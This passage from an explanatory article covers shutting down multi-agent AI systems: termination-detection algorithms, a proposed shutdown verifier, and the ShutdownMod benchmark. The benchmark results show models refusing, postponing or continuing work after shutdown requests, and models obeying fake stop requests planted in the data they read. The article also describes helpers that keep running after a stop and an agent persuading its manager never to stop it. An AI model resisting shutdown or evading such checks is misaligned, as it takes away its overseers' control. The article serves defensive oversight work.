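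Critch and Krueger argue that for many systems, such as self-driving cars and aircraft, ceasing to act is unsafe. They treat shutdown as a kind of handoff, and suggest defining a safe shutdown as reaching a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. Lu advises having a trusted replacement take over a necessary service before the agent stops, which is one way to do this.

A part needs a replacement ready before it halts only if the handover would take longer than the work can safely go unattended. The hospital clerk needs one hour to take over the oxygen order, which can wait two, so the manager can halt that agent before the clerk is ready. A moving car can go unattended for perhaps a second or two, so the driver must be ready before the software gives up control. Most of the ordering system's work could wait until the next day with little harm.

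Waiting for a replacement is harder to justify when the agent is doing damage. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't immediately restore the plants, which take days to regain capacity. In the meantime people need another source of water, which somebody has to arrange before any emergency.

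Instead of halting an agent immediately or waiting, a manager can sometimes reduce its permissions to those needed for the one service that must continue. The hospital's oxygen agent could keep only its permission to order a normal day's supply from its usual supplier until the clerk is ready. This is reasonable only if the remaining permission is harmless. An agent suspected of falsifying oxygen orders should lose that permission too, even if the clerk has to work late.

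Critch and Krueger warn that a handoff that works between one car and one driver may not work for air traffic control, where the people taking over must also coordinate with each other. They also describe the risk of letting one person decide whether to shut down an AI system that manages a city's electricity grid. For a stop that wide, a second person should probably have to agree, unless the system is already causing more harm than a blackout would.

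The clerk who takes over oxygen ordering must also read the old system's records to know which orders are open. If using a system's data made someone part of it, the clerk would become part of the stopped system by taking over, and no handoff could be complete. The records may still contain the fault that led to the stop, so the clerk should check them against the suppliers' confirmations before ordering. The clerk also needs separate authority to buy, or the fence will block the hospital's next oxygen order.

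## Checking that everything inside the line has stopped

Once the manager has drawn a boundary and halted the parts inside it, someone has to check that the halt worked. Checking one at a time whether each part is idle can give the wrong result even if every reading is correct, because the readings come at different moments and work can move from one part to another between them.

### Two empty queues

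Suppose the queue server passes instructions to a program that books trucks, and the manager's software checks whether either has anything waiting. The sequence below follows the case Zhu and Wang describe.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:05:00 | The queue server reports that its outgoing queue is empty |
| 14:05:01 | The queue server receives one last instruction and sends it on |
| 14:05:02 | The booking program reports that its incoming queue is empty |
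| 14:05:03 | The instruction arrives, and the booking program books a second truck |

Checking again may not help, since work can keep moving to whichever part the software has just checked. If helpers A and B pass a job back and forth, the software could find each of them idle at every check while the job continues.

Matocha and Camp (1998), in *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms*, compared 35 methods for this problem. They list the rules that the parts must follow:

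- A part is either active or passive.
- An active part may become passive at any time.
- Only an active part may send a message to another part.
- A passive part becomes active only if it receives such a message.

Under these rules, the work has ended exactly when every part is passive and no message is in transit. Confirming both conditions at once is hard because the parts share no clock and cannot all report their status at the same instant.

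### One signal for every message

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, gave one of the earliest solutions, which a journal published in 1980. It covers work that starts at one part and spreads as parts hand tasks to each other. Every message must eventually bring one signal back to its sender. Each part keeps two numbers: C, the signals it still has to return, and D, the signals it is still waiting for. It may return a signal only if

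C > 1, or C = 1 and D = 0

A part sends its last signal only after every part it has messaged has signaled back and it has no more messages to send. That signal goes to the part whose message first made it active.

Suppose the orchestrator starts the work. It has only a D, because the method doesn't allow messages to the part that starts everything.

| Step | Event | Orchestrator's D | A's C and D | B's C and D |
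| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The orchestrator asks A to buy packaging | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | A asks B to deal with suppliers, then goes idle | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | B sends A a new price, then goes idle; the message is in transit | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | The message arrives, and A starts work again | 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | A finishes and signals B | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 6 | B signals A | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
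| 7 | A signals the orchestrator | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At step 3 both helpers are idle, and a list of idle parts would include every part. But B can't return its own last signal until it receives one for the message it has just sent. This holds up A, so the orchestrator's D stays at 1.

Dijkstra and Scholten proved that once the work has ended, the parts return their remaining signals in a limited number of steps and the starting part's D reaches zero. They also proved that if D is zero, the work has ended. Any part still involved has not yet returned a signal to the part that first messaged it, that part has not returned its own signal either, and so on back to the starting part, whose D must then be above zero.

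The method needs as many signals as messages. According to Matocha and Camp, later researchers proved that no method can do much better in the worst case if message delivery times are unpredictable.

This could also help with marketing's translation agent, which is missing from the record of who started whom. When helper B asks the agent to write to suppliers, the request ties it to B until it signals that the letters are done. The agent would have to keep separate numbers for the ordering system, because its work for marketing may never end.

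The method only detects an ending, and a shutdown can disrupt that detection. If the manager kills helper B at step 2, A waits forever for B's signal. Killing the orchestrator removes the part that was supposed to receive the result, so the starting part should be a separate program that the manager controls. In a 1995 version by Lai and Wu, the children of a failed part report to a coordinator instead. This version assumes that a failed part stops at once and that the others can detect the failure. Li and colleagues found a process that kept running after Claude Code's stop tool reported success, which would violate that assumption.

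### Snapshots and message counts

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes how to record the state of a whole system while it runs, including messages in transit. It illustrates the difficulty with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the channel before the token leaves the first process, and records that process afterwards, the token appears in neither record. Recording the process before the token leaves and the channel afterwards can make the token appear twice.

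Their solution uses a special message called a marker:

1. A part that starts a snapshot records its own state, then sends a marker on each outgoing channel before sending anything else there.
2. A part that receives its first marker records its own state, records that channel as empty, and sends markers on its own outgoing channels.
3. A part that has already recorded its state lists whatever arrives on each channel until the marker comes through. Those messages were in transit.

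Suppose helper A sends an instruction to helper B, which is idle and starts a snapshot before the instruction arrives. B records itself as idle and sends A a marker. A, which is now also idle, records itself as idle and sends a marker back. The instruction reaches B before A's marker does, so B records the instruction as in transit. The assembled snapshot shows two idle helpers and one instruction in transit between them, so the manager can detect that the work has not ended.

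The snapshot takes time to assemble, so it is out of date when the manager sees it. That doesn't matter for what Chandy and Lamport call a stable property, which stays true once it becomes true. "The computation has terminated" is stable under the rules above, but "helper B is idle" is not.

Unlike Dijkstra and Scholten's method, snapshots don't require the work to begin at a single part or the parts to return a signal for every message. But the markers work only if each channel delivers messages in order and without errors, which agents can't rely on when they send requests over separate web connections.

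Friedemann Mattern's message-counting methods of 1987 allow messages to overtake each other. The manager's software checks how many messages every part has sent and received, then compares the totals. One round of checks isn't enough. Suppose the software checks B first, when B is idle and has sent and received nothing. A then sends B a task, B sends back a question and keeps working, and A reads the question and goes idle. When the software checks A, it finds one message sent and one received. The totals match and both helpers were idle when checked, but B is now working.

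Mattern adds a second round of counting. Here it would give totals of two sent and two received, which differ from the first round's one and one, so the software would run another round. It can report that the work has ended only when the sent and received totals from two successive rounds are all equal.

Mattern later proposed a credit-based method, which Matocha and Camp also describe. The system starts with one unit of credit. Every message carries a share of the sender's credit, and a part that goes idle passes its credit to one that is still active. If the orchestrator gives A half and A gives B half of that, B holds a quarter. When a part holding the whole unit goes idle, the work has ended. If only three quarters come back, something is still running, but its location can't be determined from the missing quarter.

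### What these methods assume about the parts

Some methods require a list of the parts in advance. One from 1988 gives every part a list of all the others, which would be out of date as soon as helper A started another helper. Dijkstra and Scholten's method and the credit method need no list, but every recipient has to follow the protocol. If B writes to a supplier's agent that never returns signals, D, B's count of unanswered messages, never falls to zero, so the manager at least knows to check B. If B instead leaves an instruction in shared memory, no count changes, and the system could appear finished while another agent acts on the instruction.

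All these methods also rely on honest reports. Matocha and Camp found no method for detecting termination that could handle parts that lie, and in 1998 they called this an open problem. They cite a 1982 proof that, without unforgeable signatures on messages, parts can agree on even a single value only if more than two thirds of them are honest, so one liar among three parts is enough to prevent agreement. Signatures would stop one part from faking another's report, but a part could still lie about its own state.

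A report can be false without deception. In the Ctrl-C test, the display showed an abort while the command was still running. The signals should therefore come from a program that watches the processes directly rather than from the agent's language model.

Timers break the rule that only a message can wake a passive part. At 14:10 every helper could be idle, with no message in transit and every count correct, and the 02:00 job would still restart the orchestrator. "All parts are idle" would not be a stable property, because it would become false after almost twelve hours.

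One repair is for the scheduler to count each scheduled job as a message received. When the orchestrator creates the 02:00 job, the scheduler returns the signal only when someone deletes the job or the work it starts has ended. The freight booking could work the same way if the freight company cooperated. The repair wouldn't cover a job the IT department created a year earlier, because the ordering system didn't send the message that created it.

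### Lu's coordinated shutdown and independent verifier

Lu's November 2026 proposals describe a shutdown controller and an independent verifier for tests of AI systems before release, but both would also be useful for a system already at work. The controller uses protected records to find related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.

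Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the shutdown can change the verifier's criteria or records. This matters because if that software left a helper off its list, it would miss the helper again if it checked the result against the same list. The verifier can also run its own tests, and it records its evidence and anything left unresolved.

Lu argues that such checks can work even on very capable agents, because checking whether a process is running is easier than doing the agent's task. The argument holds for narrow conditions like that one, but Lu notes that it doesn't extend to every safety property.

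| Check | What it could find in the ordering system | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running processes | Helper B, running on after its parent exited | A program on a rented server that nobody recorded |
| Pending tasks | Calls 4 and 5, and the 02:00 job | The freight booking and the clerk's request |
| Remaining access | A supplier login that still works | An account that helper B opened for itself |

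The checks also happen at different times, so the problem of the two empty queues can recur. If the verifier looks for processes at 14:10 and for queued tasks at 14:11, it will miss a task that leaves the queue and starts running in between. Blocking new work first prevents this, because queued tasks then can't start running between the checks.

Trying an action with the old credential shows whether the service refuses new requests, but not whether earlier ones have stopped. In Santos-Grueiro's Kubernetes trials, a new request failed while one that had already passed its permission check still saved its data. The verifier therefore also has to check requests the service accepted earlier.

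Lu states that a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered, that it depends on the quality of the evidence, and that a new check is needed after the configuration changes. Lu adds that verification takes time, so in an emergency it should follow the shutdown rather than delay it. The article proposes a design but reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often a verifier would find leftover work or how much it would miss.

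### What companies disclose about stopping their agents

A company choosing an agent product would want to know what its stop control actually stops. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products in six categories, including autonomy and control. According to ZDNET's summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *MIT*, many of the systems have no documented way to shut down a misbehaving agent. For many business products, it was also unclear whether anyone could monitor an individual run. Without a record of the run, a manager would have trouble tracing what it had started.

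The evidence is about documentation, because the researchers did no experimental testing, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, although they tried out interfaces through accounts and demonstrations where they could. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A product may therefore have a stop that isn't documented, or a documented stop that leaves helpers running. The Index also found that agents that operate web browsers offer limited ways to intervene during a run. For those products, whether anyone can issue a stop in time may matter more than what the stop reaches.

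### What ShutdownMod measures

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured whether models agree to stop. They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at some point, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The six versions of the request are:

- a plain instruction to stop;
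- an emergency halt from a human overseer;
- a production failure that needs the agent's resources;
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler;
- a notice that the requesting team has cancelled the task;
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget.

They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources, making all six requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two sources were benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for fixing software and Terminal-Bench 2 for command-line tasks. The third, SWE-chat, contains real developers' sessions. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of responses that did not comply. The last column shows how often a model obeyed a fake shutdown request hidden in the data it was reading, when it had no way to check signatures.

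| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Fake requests obeyed, of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 |
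| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Most models, especially Fable 5, complied much more often when they could check who sent the request, but some failures remained. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Compliance also depended on the wording of the request. Notices that the task had been cancelled met the least resistance in all three sources, while some models treated the budget warning as a reason to finish quickly.

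On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant responses proposed another task command instead of choosing to postpone or refuse. Those two choices made up only 17% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench, so a monitor that looked only for them would miss most cases. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and only 23.9% gave no reason for continuing. On SWE-bench, 52.1% gave no reason.

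The study doesn't count work the agent had already started. The testers blocked every task command the models proposed and replayed recordings instead of interrupting live processes. A reply agreeing to stop counted as a stop, although Biyani and colleagues note that it doesn't establish that a process has shut down permanently. An orchestrator that agreed to stop at 14:00 would get a perfect score even if helpers A and B went on buying. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an orchestrator that had persuaded the manager never to ask it to stop would also get a perfect score.

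The scoring could also count against an agent that is trying to stop cleanly. If the orchestrator postponed for a minute to check whether helper B's deposit had gone through, the test would record non-compliance. In SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that the researchers labeled accepted the request but chose "postpone", without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. These responses look more like a misunderstanding of the options than resistance.

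Khan's framework tests count effects that occur after a cancellation, which ShutdownMod does not, but they use ordinary functions in place of a language model. A test of the ordering system would need both a live model and a count of effects after the stop. The tester would let a live orchestrator start a helper, queue an order and schedule a job, then send the stop and log every effect where it occurs, such as at a dummy supplier. Logging would have to continue past the last scheduled job. For the 02:00 job, that means waiting more than twelve hours or moving the test machines' clocks forward.
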